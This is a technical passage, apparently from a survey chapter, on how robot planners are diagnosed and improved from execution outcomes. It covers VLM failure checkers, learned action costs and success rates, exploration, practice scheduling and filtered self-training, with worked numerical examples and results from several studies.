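In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM to judge whether a subtask succeeded and, if not, to explain why. Its input is a grid of images, with one row per camera and one column per key moment. The researchers made the 49,000 training examples by altering simulated demonstrations to fail in seven ways. Five are errors of motion or grip, and the other two are acting on the wrong object and acting in the wrong order, such as moving a cube to a drawer before opening the drawer. AHA correctly judged 70% of the subtasks in its own test set and 64% of those in REFLECT's real recordings. Duan and colleagues do not break these figures down by type of failure.

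A more recent system, by Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, asks separate questions about the plan and its execution. Before the robot moves, the model receives the instruction, the plan and an image of the scene, and judges whether the plan is correct. After each subtask, it receives images from before and after, and judges whether the subtask succeeded. On four test sets taken together, it recognised 92% of the valid plans and 91% of the successful subtasks. Its detection rate for failures depends on the type:

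| Error in the plan | Detected | Error in execution | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | 100% | No progress | 96% |
| Wrong target place or state | 90% | Imprecise grasp or push | 89% |
| Wrong order | 88% | Gripper does not close | 86% |
| Missing step | 86% | Wrong object | 85% |
| Wrong object | 63% | Wrong final place or state | 61% |

Guardian's plan check does worst on wrong objects, the kind of mistake that caused most of *OntoPlan*'s failures. Its planning scores may also be too high, because Pacaud and colleagues made the bad plans by altering correct ones. A script swapped, deleted or inserted steps, or a language model changed one object or place. A planner's own mistakes may be more plausible and so harder to detect. For execution, Guardian reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.63 on the benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues, which covers a wider range of sources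 but does not test the plan check.

False alarms become a problem as the planner improves. Overall, Guardian detects 85% of invalid plans and rejects 8% of valid ones. If 90 of 100 plans are valid, it flags about seven valid plans and eight or nine invalid ones, so nearly half of the flagged plans are valid. Pacaud and colleagues also found that a poor checker can be worse than none. Their physical robot completed 34 of 60 undisturbed trials without a checker, 28 with the general VLM that Guardian is built on, and 44 with Guardian.

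The written reasons help developers find out why a verdict was wrong. In 300 sampled cases, Guardian's verdict always matched its reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, the error usually began in the description of the images (68% to 93% of wrong verdicts, depending on the test set). A developer should therefore check the description against the images before trusting a verdict, even when the explanation is fluent.

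### Correct steps that the robot cannot carry out

Suppose a robot's gripper has fingers too thick to pick up a napkin lying flat on the table. "Pick up the napkin" is still the right step in general, and a VLM checking the plan will approve it, but every plan that contains that step fails on this robot.

In evaluating the planner of a robot with dexterous hands, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TouchWorld*, distinguish subtasks that are wrong for the scene from those that are right but outside the behaviour the controller has learned. Their best planner chose the correct subtask 88% of the time, while execution succeeded 65% of the time. Without memory of earlier subtasks, the figures were 73% and 60%, so memory raised correct choices by 15 points but success by only 5. The gap between 88% and 65% does not measure how many subtasks were beyond the controller's abilities, because it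 also includes ordinary execution errors, and the 65% matches the system's success rate on whole tasks.

Whether to count such a failure against the planner depends on what the developer wants from it. A planner for this particular robot should learn to avoid the step, perhaps by sweeping the napkin off the edge of the table into the bin. But that lesson becomes wrong once the robot gets a better gripper or controller. A label such as "not achievable with controller version 3" records the failure without marking the step as a mistake. Grislain and colleagues address the same mismatch by training the planner and the controller jointly, so that each adapts to the other.

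### What to fix

The planner needs fixing when a step's preconditions are false even though the earlier steps worked, or when every step worked but the goal is still not met. Fixing it does not always require retraining. If the planner lacks information, more training on outcomes may only teach it to guess better. Wang and colleagues kept the same planner model but gave it a summary of a demonstration of a similar task and a searchable memory of earlier camera images. They also made some changes to the robot's positioning. Failures from choosing the wrong place or container for an object fell from nine to zero.

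When a step's preconditions are met but it succeeds only sometimes and often fails across many different plans, the controller is the part to improve. Developers can then train the controller on the failed rollouts and keep the planner's correct choices as training examples.

Sometimes no available skill can do what the next step needs, so the skill library must be extended. Garrabé and colleagues added a parameter to the grasp skill so that the robot can be told to take the charger by its plug. Wang and colleagues' robot often stopped at the right counter but in a position where its arm could not do the job. They added commands that let the planner check and correct the robot's position, which raised success from 29% to 40%, the largest gain from any single group of changes.

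Together, the changes raised success from 19% to 47%, and from 18% to 49% on episodes not used during development. More attempts got far enough to fail at a later stage, and most of the remaining failures came from manipulation, such as dropped or misplaced objects. Developers therefore have to repeat the diagnosis after each round of changes, because the share of failures from each cause changes too.

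## Learning success rates and costs for planners that search

A diagnosis of failed steps is easiest to use when the planner searches over symbolic actions, because the developer can correct the action descriptions without changing the search program. A hand-written description assumes that "pick up the napkin" always works when its preconditions hold. The developer can use the robot's logs to find how often it works, and in which situations. This is the oldest form of the training loop, and it was already using data from a mobile robot in 1997.

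### From log entries to action costs

Each executed step gives one training example. The input describes the situation, including the object, its position, the time of day and the controller's version. The target output is whether the step succeeded or how long it took. Because the model learns to predict the outcome, a failed attempt is as useful as a successful one, unlike in filtered self-training, and a failure at step 4 does not change the labels for steps 1 to 3.

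The model can be small. It is often a decision tree, which sorts the recorded cases by a series of questions, such as "Is the napkin lying flat?" Each branch ends in the success rate or average cost of the cases that match it.

Search programs are better at minimising a sum than at maximising a product of success rates, so Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo (2013), in *Integrating Planning, Execution, and Learning to Improve Plan Execution*, give each action the cost −log *p*, where *p* is its success rate:

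$$-\log \prod_i p_i = \sum_i -\log p_i$$

If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. Take two ways of lifting a napkin off the table, with invented success rates:

| Plan | First step | Second step | Whole plan | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide it to the table's edge, then pinch it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.157 |
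| Line up the gripper above it, then grasp it flat | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.367 |

The first plan is better, even though its first step is less reliable than the second plan's. A planner without success rates may pick either plan, because they are equally long.

This cost is appropriate when one failed step ends the attempt. If the robot can retry a failed step, time may matter more. A step that takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *p* takes *t*/*p* seconds on average, counting retries. Suppose sliding takes 20 seconds, lining up takes 5, and either grasp takes 10. The first plan needs about 32 seconds on average and the second about 19, so the less reliable plan is faster.

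### ROGUE, an office delivery robot

Karen Haigh and Manuela Veloso built ROGUE, the planning and learning software for Xavier, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that ran errands such as delivering mail. *Learning Situation-Dependent Costs* (Haigh and Veloso, 1998) used the robot's logs to improve its choice of routes. *Learning Situation-Dependent Rules* (Haigh and Veloso, 1999) applied the approach to the task planner, which decides which errands to do and in what order. Haigh's doctoral thesis, *Situation-Dependent Learning for Interleaved Planning and Robot Execution* (1998), gives the fullest account of both.

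The route planner used A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path, on a map of corridor segments and doors. Each trip along a segment was a training example, but the log did not list segments. Xavier's navigation software never fixed on one position and kept a probability for every position the robot might be in. Haigh's program therefore first reconstructed the most likely path from these probabilities and then matched it to segments of the map. The cost of a segment was

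$$C = \frac{v\,t}{l}$$

where *v* is the intended speed, *t* the time spent on the segment and *l* its length on the map. A robot that should travel at 0.35 metres per second and covers 7 metres in 20 seconds gets a cost of 1. If people block the way and it needs 60 seconds, the cost is 3.

Each example stored this cost with the time, weekday, date, speed, previous segment and destination. Haigh's program then fitted a regression tree (a decision tree that predicts a number) for every segment with enough data. Before planning a route, Xavier looked up each segment's cost for the current situation.

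Haigh first tested this in a simulated exhibition hall where obstacles filled one corridor at certain hours, depending on the weekday. The robot made 651 runs with about 306,500 segment trips, and the trees recovered the hours when the corridor was blocked. The average learned cost was 0.73 for a corridor that was always clear, 1.13 for one with occasional obstacles and 3.28 for one that was always cluttered. For five trips at three different times, the new routes cost 20%, 46% and 25% less in total than the old ones. However, Haigh calculated the totals for both old and new routes from the learned costs, which A\* minimises, rather than from measured travel times, so the new routes could hardly have come out worse.

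Some of the learned patterns were probably noise. For one corridor segment that was always clear, the tree gave a cost of 2.03 after about 3 p.m. in the first half of the month, based on eight examples, and 0.70 in the second half, based on four.

The physical robot made 59 runs between April and October 1997, which produced 72,516 segment trips. The trees assigned a high cost around lunchtime to the building's lobby, which had food carts and crowds. They also assigned the lobby a higher cost in the late afternoon. This surprised Haigh, who then found that students gathered there after classes.

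Old data can mislead a planner when the building changes. In another simulation, Haigh moved the obstacles from one corridor to another partway through. The learned costs adapted quickly but fluctuated when the training data held only the last 10 runs, and were much steadier with 30. Haigh recommends keeping as much history as possible, because a tree that has the date as a feature can separate old conditions from new ones. In a log of skills, the controller's version could be used as a feature in the same way.

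For the task planner, Haigh replaced travel costs with 0 for success and 1 for failure, and turned each branch of the tree into a rule. A rule selected an errand or step if its predicted failure rate was below 0.25, rejected it if the rate was above 0.75, and gave a weaker preference for values in between. All of these tests ran in simulation.

In the first test, office doors were open or closed at random. From 3,987 visits, the system learned to put off a pickup or delivery when the front sonar measured less than 150 cm. In one run, the robot skipped a closed office, served the next one and came back to find the first door open. The robot can only take this reading once it stands at the door, so such a rule can change the order of execution but cannot improve a plan made in advance. Rules that use features such as the time of day can also improve the plan itself.

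In the second test, all doors were open from 10:00 to 20:00 and closed otherwise. The system learned to reject errands before 9:58 and after 19:56. It also learned to avoid one of the two offices, room 5316, during opening hours. The robot often stopped several feet short of the right position there, so its sonar faced a wall and the log recorded a closed door on 69% of visits. The cause was probably the long drive down a featureless corridor, but the tree was not given the distance travelled, so it used the room number instead. Its prediction for that room would become wrong if someone improved the navigation.

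Karapinar, Sariel-Talay and colleagues ran into the same problem with a physical robot in *Learning Guided Planning for Robust Task Execution in Cognitive Robotics*. The robot failed to pick up a red cylindrical box because the box was deformed and the sonar could not detect it properly. The robot had no feature for the deformation, so it could associate the failure only with properties such as colour, shape and size.

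### Higher costs, new preconditions and dead ends

Karapinar and colleagues compare three ways a planner can use a prediction that an action will fail: follow a rule that rejects the action in that situation, add a precondition to the action, or raise its cost. The first two forbid the action, while a higher cost leaves it available if nothing else works. They therefore raise the cost after a harmless failure and add a precondition if the failure caused damage or the robot cannot tell whether it did. In their simulation, the robot failed to pick up a ball and to place a bottle on a tray. Under the new plan, it pushed the ball and carried the bottle separately, which avoided both failed actions but took 43 seconds instead of 22.

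Jiménez and colleagues make a related distinction in PELA (Planning, Execution, and Learning Architecture). After each action, their system compares the new state with the one expected from the action's description. A match is a success. A mismatch is a failure if the planner can still find a way to the goal, and a dead end if it can't. The system then trains a decision tree to predict when each outcome occurs.

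In one test domain, a car may get a flat tyre on any move, and only some places have a spare. Moves to places with a spare succeeded 97 times out of 226, and moves to places without one succeeded 62 times out of 126. The second success rate is higher (49% against 43%), but the other 64 moves ended with a stranded car. PELA gives any branch of the tree that contains a dead end an effectively infinite cost. For the other branches, it estimates the success rate from *s* successes in *n* attempts as

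$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+n}$$

This estimate follows from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the first attempt. It adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. For moves to places with a spare, it gives 98/228, or 0.43.

Jiménez and colleagues then compared a standard planner, FF, with and without the learned costs on 450 attempts in each of six simulated domains. Both versions replanned after a failure.

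| Domain | Dead ends possible | Solved without learning | Solved with learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 443 | 450 |
| Slippery gripper | no | 369 | 450 |
| Rovers | no | 450 | 421 |
| Open stacks | yes | 0 | 90 |
| Triangle tyre world | yes | 5 | 50 |
| Satellites | yes | 0 | 300 |

Learning helped most where a wrong action could not be undone. In the rovers domain, replanning after a failure was quick, and searching with the learned costs took about 12 times as long in total, so learning made the results worse. The researchers also chose or modified the domains so that the shortest plan was often not the safest, which favours a planner with learned success rates.

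Success rates can also change from one task to the next. In *Planning Surface Cleaning Tasks by Learning Uncertain Drag Actions Outcomes*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras had a physical robot arm sweep lentils off a table with a cloth. The arm picked up the cloth by itself and held it differently each time. Pushing two groups of lentils together usually worked with one grasp but usually failed with another. The system therefore updated the probability of each action's outcomes while it cleaned, and replanned after every action. Over four repetitions of the experiment, the number of actions needed fell as the estimates improved.

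To save time, the arm stopped checking an action's results after 12 trials, which were enough to adapt to a new grasp but too few to measure a success rate precisely. The bound that Martínez and colleagues use guarantees only that, with 90% confidence, an estimate from 12 trials is within about 0.35 of the true rate.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) replaces the decision tree with a neural network. This network, called a skill effect model, predicts from a 3D scan how a skill will change the relations between objects, such as whether a cup will be inside a box. The planner searches for the sequence of skills most likely to produce the desired relations. When the relations after a step differ from the prediction, the system rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the skill. If the simulated result matches the real one, the model was wrong, and the system can correct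 it with simulated data. If the results differ, the simulator is inaccurate, and more data from it would not help.

One failure provides too little data to retrain a large network, so the system generates many simulated scenes with the same relations between objects as in the failed attempt. It runs the failed skill in these scenes, using the settings for which the model's predictions are least certain, then fine-tunes the model on the outcomes. Huang and colleagues report that this worked better than several alternatives in simulation and on a physical robot. Unlike a cost table, this method can correct predictions for scenes the robot has never encountered, but a person can't directly read what the model has learned.

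### Actions the planner stops trying

All of these methods get their data from actions that the robot has carried out, and the planner chooses most of those actions. Suppose that sliding a napkin to the table's edge works 80% of the time but fails on the first two attempts. This happens to one in 25 such actions. With a uniform prior, the estimate is now

$$\frac{1+0}{2+2} = 0.25$$

If the robot has another method with an estimate of 0.7, the planner will use that one from then on. The log gets no new entries for sliding, so its estimate stays at 0.25. Overestimates get corrected, because the planner keeps choosing the overrated action until its failures bring the estimate down. An action with no record has an estimate of 0.5, so the planner won't try it either while a method with 0.7 is available, even if the action's true success rate is 0.95.

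Jiménez and colleagues tested planners in the slippery gripper domain, where a wet gripper drops blocks more often but drying it adds a step. Planners that looked for short plans rarely dried the gripper, so the system was slow to learn that drying helped. Choosing actions at random did not solve the problem in every domain. A rover can send data only after driving to the right place and taking a sample, and random choices almost never produced that sequence.

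A common compromise is to follow the planner some of the time and choose at random otherwise. In one setting, the system followed the planner 75% of the time. But no single mixture was best in every domain. When the system planned with its latest estimates while still learning, only the version without random choices solved the satellite problems. In the tyre domain, that version did no better than a planner without learning, because all its experience came from the shortest routes.

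Another remedy is to start with optimistic estimates. Martínez and colleagues assume at first that every action always produces its best outcome, and reduce the weight of this assumption as trials accumulate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + w}{n + w}, \qquad w = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is again the number of successes in *n* trials. After two failures the estimate is still 0.78, so the planner would try sliding the napkin again before switching to the method with 0.7. Three failures in a row would push the estimate below 0.7, but an action that works 80% of the time fails all of its first three trials in less than 1% of cases. However, the robot also has to try every useless action about three times.

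Correcting a bad estimate later is harder. If the estimate for sliding starts at 0.25 with the uniform prior and the true rate is 0.8, the estimate takes about 18 more attempts to reach 0.7. But the developer doesn't know the true rate in advance. If it really is 0.25, the robot completes about eight fewer tasks in those 18 attempts than it would have with the other method. Some failures also break things, which is one reason Huang and colleagues explore in a simulator.

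### Choosing what to practise

A robot can also explore when nobody is waiting for it. It may use these practice attempts to improve a skill as well as measure it. Because practice time is limited, the robot then has to choose which skills to practice.

Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate (EES) is a method that estimates how well each skill works and how much practice would improve it, then has the robot practice the skill whose improvement would most help with its tasks. Its developers tested it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments* describes the help the robot needed, including low tables that made objects easier to see and a 3D-printed handle on a brush. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure when the robot overlooked an object or misjudged its position. That is reasonable for measuring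 the whole system, but it can underestimate a skill when the vision system caused the failure.

EES looks only one round of practice ahead. Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Practice*, show with a small example why this can go wrong. A robot can earn a reward of 1 with skill A alone, or a reward of 4 with skills B and C in sequence. Each skill works 10% of the time and improves by 10 percentage points per practice episode. The expected reward after one episode is:

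- Practise A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- Practise B or C: 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08

With a method that looks one step ahead, the robot practises A every time and ends with a reward of 1. With 20 episodes, it could have perfected both B and C and earned 4. With only six episodes, practising A is the better choice, because it gives an expected reward of 0.7, while splitting the episodes between B and C gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.64.

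Vats and colleagues' method predicts each skill's success rate after any amount of practice, then computes how to divide the whole practice budget among the skills to get the best plan. In a simulated task, a robot had to put an object into one of three drawers, with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The method practised for the easiest drawer when the budget was 100 episodes, the middle one when it was 150 and the most rewarding one when it was 250. The one-step methods kept practising for the easiest drawer. On a physical arm, Vats and colleagues' method chose to learn to start a toaster when the budget was 30 episodes, and to open and close a microwave for a higher reward when it was 60.

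The division of practice time is provably optimal only if the predicted rates of improvement are correct. The method estimates these rates from recent practice, so a skill that improves slowly at first and quickly later could get too little time.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a form of practice that would also address the untried-action trap. The robot would practise the weakest part of a valuable task, then run the trial most likely to refute what it had stored, keeping all other conditions the same. In the napkin example, it would slide the napkin again under the conditions of the first two failures before the planner gave up on the action.

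After a robot practices a skill, an estimate of the skill's success rate that pools old and new attempts will be too low, so the planner may avoid the skill even though the robot has just learned it. Developers can prevent this by giving recent attempts more weight or by keeping a separate estimate for each version of the skill.

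## Training a planner on its own successful plans

A search-based planner can use success rates directly, because developers can attach a number to each action. The output of a planner that generates text or images depends instead on millions or billions of parameters, which developers usually change by training the model on examples. In filtered self-training, these examples are the planner's own successful plans.

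### The algorithm

The method needs a planner that already succeeds some of the time. In each round, developers sample one or more plans per situation from the current planner, with enough randomness that the plans differ. The robot executes the plans, and developers train the planner on those the success judge accepts. If developers keep every success, easy tasks dominate the training set. With ten attempts per task, a task with a 90% success rate gives nine examples on average, while one with a 10% success rate gives one. Keeping one success per situation, or capping the number per task, reduces this imbalance.

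### How the planner's choices shift

Suppose the robot's camera cannot see the dishwasher, and its door is already open in a third of attempts. Plan A opens the dishwasher before picking up the cup. Plan B picks up the cup first and gets stuck if the door is closed. If the controller completes everything else 90% of the time, A succeeds in 90% of attempts and B in 30%. The planner starts by choosing each plan half the time.

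Out of 100 attempts, about 45 succeed with plan A and about 15 with plan B. These successes form the training set, so about 75% of its examples contain plan A. Supervised training moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training data, so the new planner chooses A about 75% of the time.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the planner chooses plan *y* in situation *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) for that plan's success rate. The share of plan *y* among the successes is

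$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, p(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, p(x,y')}$$

The denominator is the planner's average success rate in that situation. A plan's share therefore grows if the plan works more often than average and shrinks if it works less often. For the two dishwasher plans, three rounds give:

| | Share of plan A | Share of plan B | Overall success |
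|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| After round 2 | 90% | 10% | 84% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 4% | 88% |

Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so they go from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. After *k* rounds, a plan's share is proportional to its starting share times *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is its success rate. The planner improves even though a quarter of the first training set is plan B's lucky successes. With graded rewards, the same formula holds if *p* is the expected reward.

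For a planner that chooses one step at a time, *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds after a given step if the current planner chooses the remaining steps. Opening the dishwasher first gets little credit if the planner then usually leaves out the napkin. The credit grows over successive training rounds as the planner gets better at choosing the steps that follow.

### How much one round can gain

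Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this update never lowers the success rate, and gives the size of the gain. For a planner that writes the whole plan at once, the relative gain in a given situation is

$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } p}{\text{mean of } p}\right)^2$$

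where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the plans that the old planner samples. In the dishwasher example, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the gain is 0.5² = 25%, which takes success from 60% to 75%. For a planner that chooses step by step, the gain from any point in the task is at least this large.

So the planner learns quickly when its plans differ a lot in how often they work, and slowly when they don't. In Russo's example of slow learning, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of training raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. At that pace, the planner would need about 110 rounds to choose the better option 90% of the time.

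The same quantity also measures how far the planner's probabilities have moved. In the dishwasher example, A's probability rose by half and B's fell by half, so the average of the squared changes is again 25%. Russo points out that developers can compute this from the old and new models without new rollouts. If the probabilities have barely moved, the round has achieved little, and developers don't need to run the robot to find that out.

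These results assume unlimited rollouts and a model that fits them exactly. With ten rollouts, the worse plan may have more successes by chance, and training then makes the planner worse. Russo does not establish how well the measure of change works in real training runs.

### Plans that the planner never learns

The formula multiplies a plan's current probability by its success rate in the data, so the plan's new share is zero if the planner gives it zero probability or if it has never worked. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds approach the best performance possible with the actions that the starting model sometimes takes. These rounds cannot reach a better plan that requires other actions.

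Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and training on one plan can make similar plans more likely. In practice, the problem is plans too rare to appear in the rollouts. A plan with a 1% share has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts. If it appears often enough for the formula to apply, and it works 90% of the time while everything else works 30% of the time, its share grows to 3%, 8%, 21% and 45% over four rounds. A good plan that starts out rare therefore needs extra rounds but can still become the most common.

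The variety of plans also shrinks from round to round. If the dishwasher example includes a plan C with a success rate of 70%, and all three plans start with a one-third share, the average success rate is 63%, so C's share grows to 37% in the first round. But the average then rises to 73%, above C's success rate, so C loses share in every later round. In the long run, every plan except the best loses share in this way.

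The formula preserves the relative shares of two equally good plans, but chance can eliminate one of them. If one happens to supply seven of their ten successes, the next planner generates the two plans at a ratio of 70 to 30, and nothing in the update restores the balance. If one plan disappears, the robot may have no good alternative when the other is impossible, for example because the sponge is missing. Later rounds also have fewer different plans to compare.

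*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes a related problem in language models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would. To address this, the paper has the model sample deliberately different approaches to hard tasks for its training data, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

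### Expert iteration and STaR

Two earlier methods find solutions that the model would not have produced by itself. Expert iteration does this by searching. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex. In each position, a search program (the "expert") simulated thousands of continuations to find good moves, and the network learned to imitate it. The network then guided the next search, which won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. Unlike filtered self-training, expert iteration also learns from lost games, because the search supplies a training target for every position. A robot developer could train a planner in the same way by running the search in a simulator, if the simulator is accurate enough.

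*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites expert iteration as an inspiration but replaces its search with a filter. A language model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. The model eventually stopped solving new problems, because the problems it failed added nothing to the training set. The researchers therefore showed it the correct answer to each failed problem and asked for reasoning that led there. They removed the answer from the input before training, as Tao and colleagues later did with their robot's hints. The model answered 72.5% of common-sense test questions correctly, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly.

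For a planner, the hint could be a person's suggestion or a plan from a stronger model. The robot would still have to carry out the resulting plan to find out whether it works.

### ORCHID

ORCHID, a system by Grislain and colleagues, is the main test of filtered self-training on a robot planner. Its planner uses the first camera image and the instruction to generate eight subgoal images that lead to the finished task. The controller receives the current camera image and the next subgoal image and outputs a short sequence of movements.

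Grislain and colleagues trained both parts on human demonstrations from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with a robot arm at a table. The table has a drawer, a slider, two lights and three blocks, and there are 34 tasks with 150 demonstrations each. Then the loop began. In each situation, the robot had up to five attempts, and the program kept only the first success. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of getting an example from *K* attempts is

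$$1-(1-p)^K$$

so five attempts yield an example in 67% of situations if *p* is 20%, but in only 5% if *p* is 1%. The program collected 150 successes per task, added them to the existing data and retrained the planner and the controller from scratch.

ORCHID trains the planner to output eight evenly spaced camera images from the successful rollout instead of the images it originally generated, so the planner learns to propose states that the controller has actually reached. The formula for filtered self-training describes ORCHID only roughly, because the training loop replaces the images in the plans as well as filtering the plans.

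The choice of starting scenes made a large difference. Two thirds of the new examples began where an earlier rollout had ended, with a new instruction, and the rest began from the simulator's standard starting states. Grislain and colleagues also tried standard starts alone, in a version that needs less computation because it fine-tunes the existing models on only the new data. After one round, the robot completed all five instructions in a chain 15% of the time, about half as often as before. With both kinds of start, it did so 51% of the time. The robot trained only from standard starts had not practised on the scenes that arise after several tasks, when the table no longer looks like any standard starting state.

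The main test gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before the first failure. The results are averages over 1,000 chains and three training runs:

| Round | Tasks completed in a row | All five completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrations only) | 2.69 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.64 | 54% |
| 2 | 4.05 | 64% |
| 3 | 4.28 | 71% |
| 4 | 4.42 | 75% |
| 4, with longer training | 4.52 | 78% |

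The final score is higher than the 4.35 of FLOWER, a VLA about twice ORCHID's size that had been trained on internet data and 250,000 robot recordings. But the comparison is uneven because FLOWER's only data from CALVIN was the demonstrations, while ORCHID collected about 20,000 further rollouts in the simulator used for the test.

Much of the improvement came from tasks where the robot must push or rotate a block in a given direction. At first it succeeded at 50% to 60% of these, because it chose the direction almost at random. This resembles the dishwasher example, in which two plans are roughly equally likely but have very different success rates. Filtering works fastest in such cases. Stacking blocks depends more on fine control than on the choice of plan, and its success rate grew only by a factor of about 1.25 over three rounds.

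Grislain and colleagues also checked whether the successful rollouts stayed limited to situations the planner could already handle. The spread of starting scenes in these rollouts grew by 19% over three rounds. But each round's dataset includes all the earlier ones, so the spread was unlikely to shrink. The researchers also measured only the variety of scenes, not the variety of plans for a given scene.

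In a separate simulated environment with ten block tasks, training started with only ten demonstrations per task. Average success rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds, slightly above the 70% that the system reached with ten times as many demonstrations and no self-training. Pushing improved from about 20% and lifting from 12%, both to around 80%, but stacking stayed near zero because the robot produced no successes to train on.

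### Retraining the planner, the controller or both

To find out which part caused the improvement, Grislain and colleagues trained a second planner and a second controller only on first-round rollouts, as many as there had been demonstrations, and tested all four combinations of planner and controller. The subgoal error in the table is the distance, in pixel values, between the planned image and the actual camera image.

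| Planner trained on | Controller trained on | Tasks in a row | Error, all subgoals | Error, last subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations | demonstrations | 2.69 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| rollouts | demonstrations | 2.45 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| demonstrations | rollouts | 2.86 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| rollouts | rollouts | 2.89 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

Retraining the planner alone made its subgoals easier to reach but lowered task success. Grislain and colleagues explain the drop by noting that an image of the gripper at a block does not determine how the arm should approach or grasp it. The old controller had learned its approaches from human demonstrations, and those approaches did not suit the new planner's images.

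The new controller had become better at following this particular planner, but not better in general. With subgoals taken from human demonstrations, it completed 87.6% of single tasks, compared with 90.0% for the old controller.

The table also suggests that the retrained planner contributed little in the first round. Retraining the controller alone gained 0.17 tasks, and retraining the planner as well added only 0.03. Replacing the demonstrations with rollouts gained 0.20 tasks in total, while adding the rollouts to the demonstrations gained 0.95. Most of the first round's improvement therefore probably came from doubling the data, and less from the better match between planner and controller that Grislain and colleagues emphasise.

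In *Beyond Flat Policies*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch by freezing the planner while they train the controller with reinforcement learning. They argue that a reward for the whole task does not show whether a failure came from the plan or its execution, and that a changing planner would keep giving the controller unfamiliar subgoals. ORCHID's result when only the planner was retrained supports the second argument. However, a frozen planner never learns from outcomes, so one that chooses the wrong direction half the time will continue to do so.

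*RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also favours changing both the planning layer and the motion model. In the planning layer, GPT-6 Astra writes and repairs robot programs, keeps notes on past failures and sets rules for when to call the motion model. The motion model trains on successful rollouts and on the repairs. The system started at about 30% success on a simulated benchmark. After three rounds, it reached 46% when only the planning layer changed, 49% when only the motion model changed and 68% when both did. The joint gain of about 38 points slightly exceeds the sum of the separate gains. However, the planning layer improved through new code and notes, not retraining, so the result supports adapting both parts together but is not evidence for filtered self-training of a planner.

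Retraining only the planner may cause fewer problems if it picks from a fixed list of skills, because "pick up the cup" still triggers the same skill in the controller. But the retrained planner may start to call that skill in unfamiliar situations, such as when the cup is inside a cupboard.

### From simulation to physical robots

All of ORCHID's results come from simulation, where the program can restore any scene and check exactly whether a task succeeded. Each round on CALVIN needed 5,100 successes. At one minute per attempt, a single physical robot would need 85 hours per round even if it never failed. Grislain and colleagues suggest using VLMs to judge success on real robots, but any failures that a VLM judged as successes would enter the training set. One part of the method, starting from the end of an earlier rollout, may be easier on a physical robot because a person only has to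 give the next instruction, without tidying up.

The evidence from motion models is mixed. In *Beyond Imitation*, training on successful rollouts alone raised a physical robot's success rate from 40% to 55% at stacking cups and from 25% to 30% at inserting a wallet, and then progress stalled. A method that also learned from failures reached 90% and 80% with the same number of rollouts. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, found no gain beyond measurement noise from adding the successes from 1,000 rollouts to 1,000 demonstrations, or from 10,000 rollouts to 10,000 demonstrations. The models had succeeded in 32% and 60% of these rollouts, respectively, so the lack of gain was probably not due to a shortage of successes. Perhaps the successful and failed movements were too similar for filtering out the failures to make a difference.

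The same can happen to a planner whose plans are mostly right. If nearly all failures come from the controller, the planner's plans have similar success rates, and filtering them changes little. In Wang and colleagues' tests of a household robot, for example, even a perfect planner with the same controller could have raised success from 19% to at most 36%.

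## Using graded rewards and failures in supervised training

Filtering sorts rollouts only by success or failure and keeps the successes. It gives a plan with a needless detour the same weight as a direct one, and it discards failed plans even when only the last step went wrong. This can throw away a lot of useful information, as the cup-stacking results in *Beyond Imitation* showed.

Filtering also ignores how hard the situation was. A success in a scene where the planner nearly always succeeds is weak evidence that the plan was good, and a success where it nearly always fails is strong evidence. The advantage takes this into account:

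$$A(x,y) = Q(x,y) - V(x)$$

Here *V*(*x*) is the current planner's expected reward in situation *x*, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) is the expected reward if it chooses plan *y* there. In the dishwasher example, the two plans are equally likely and work 90% and 30% of the time, so *V* is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3.

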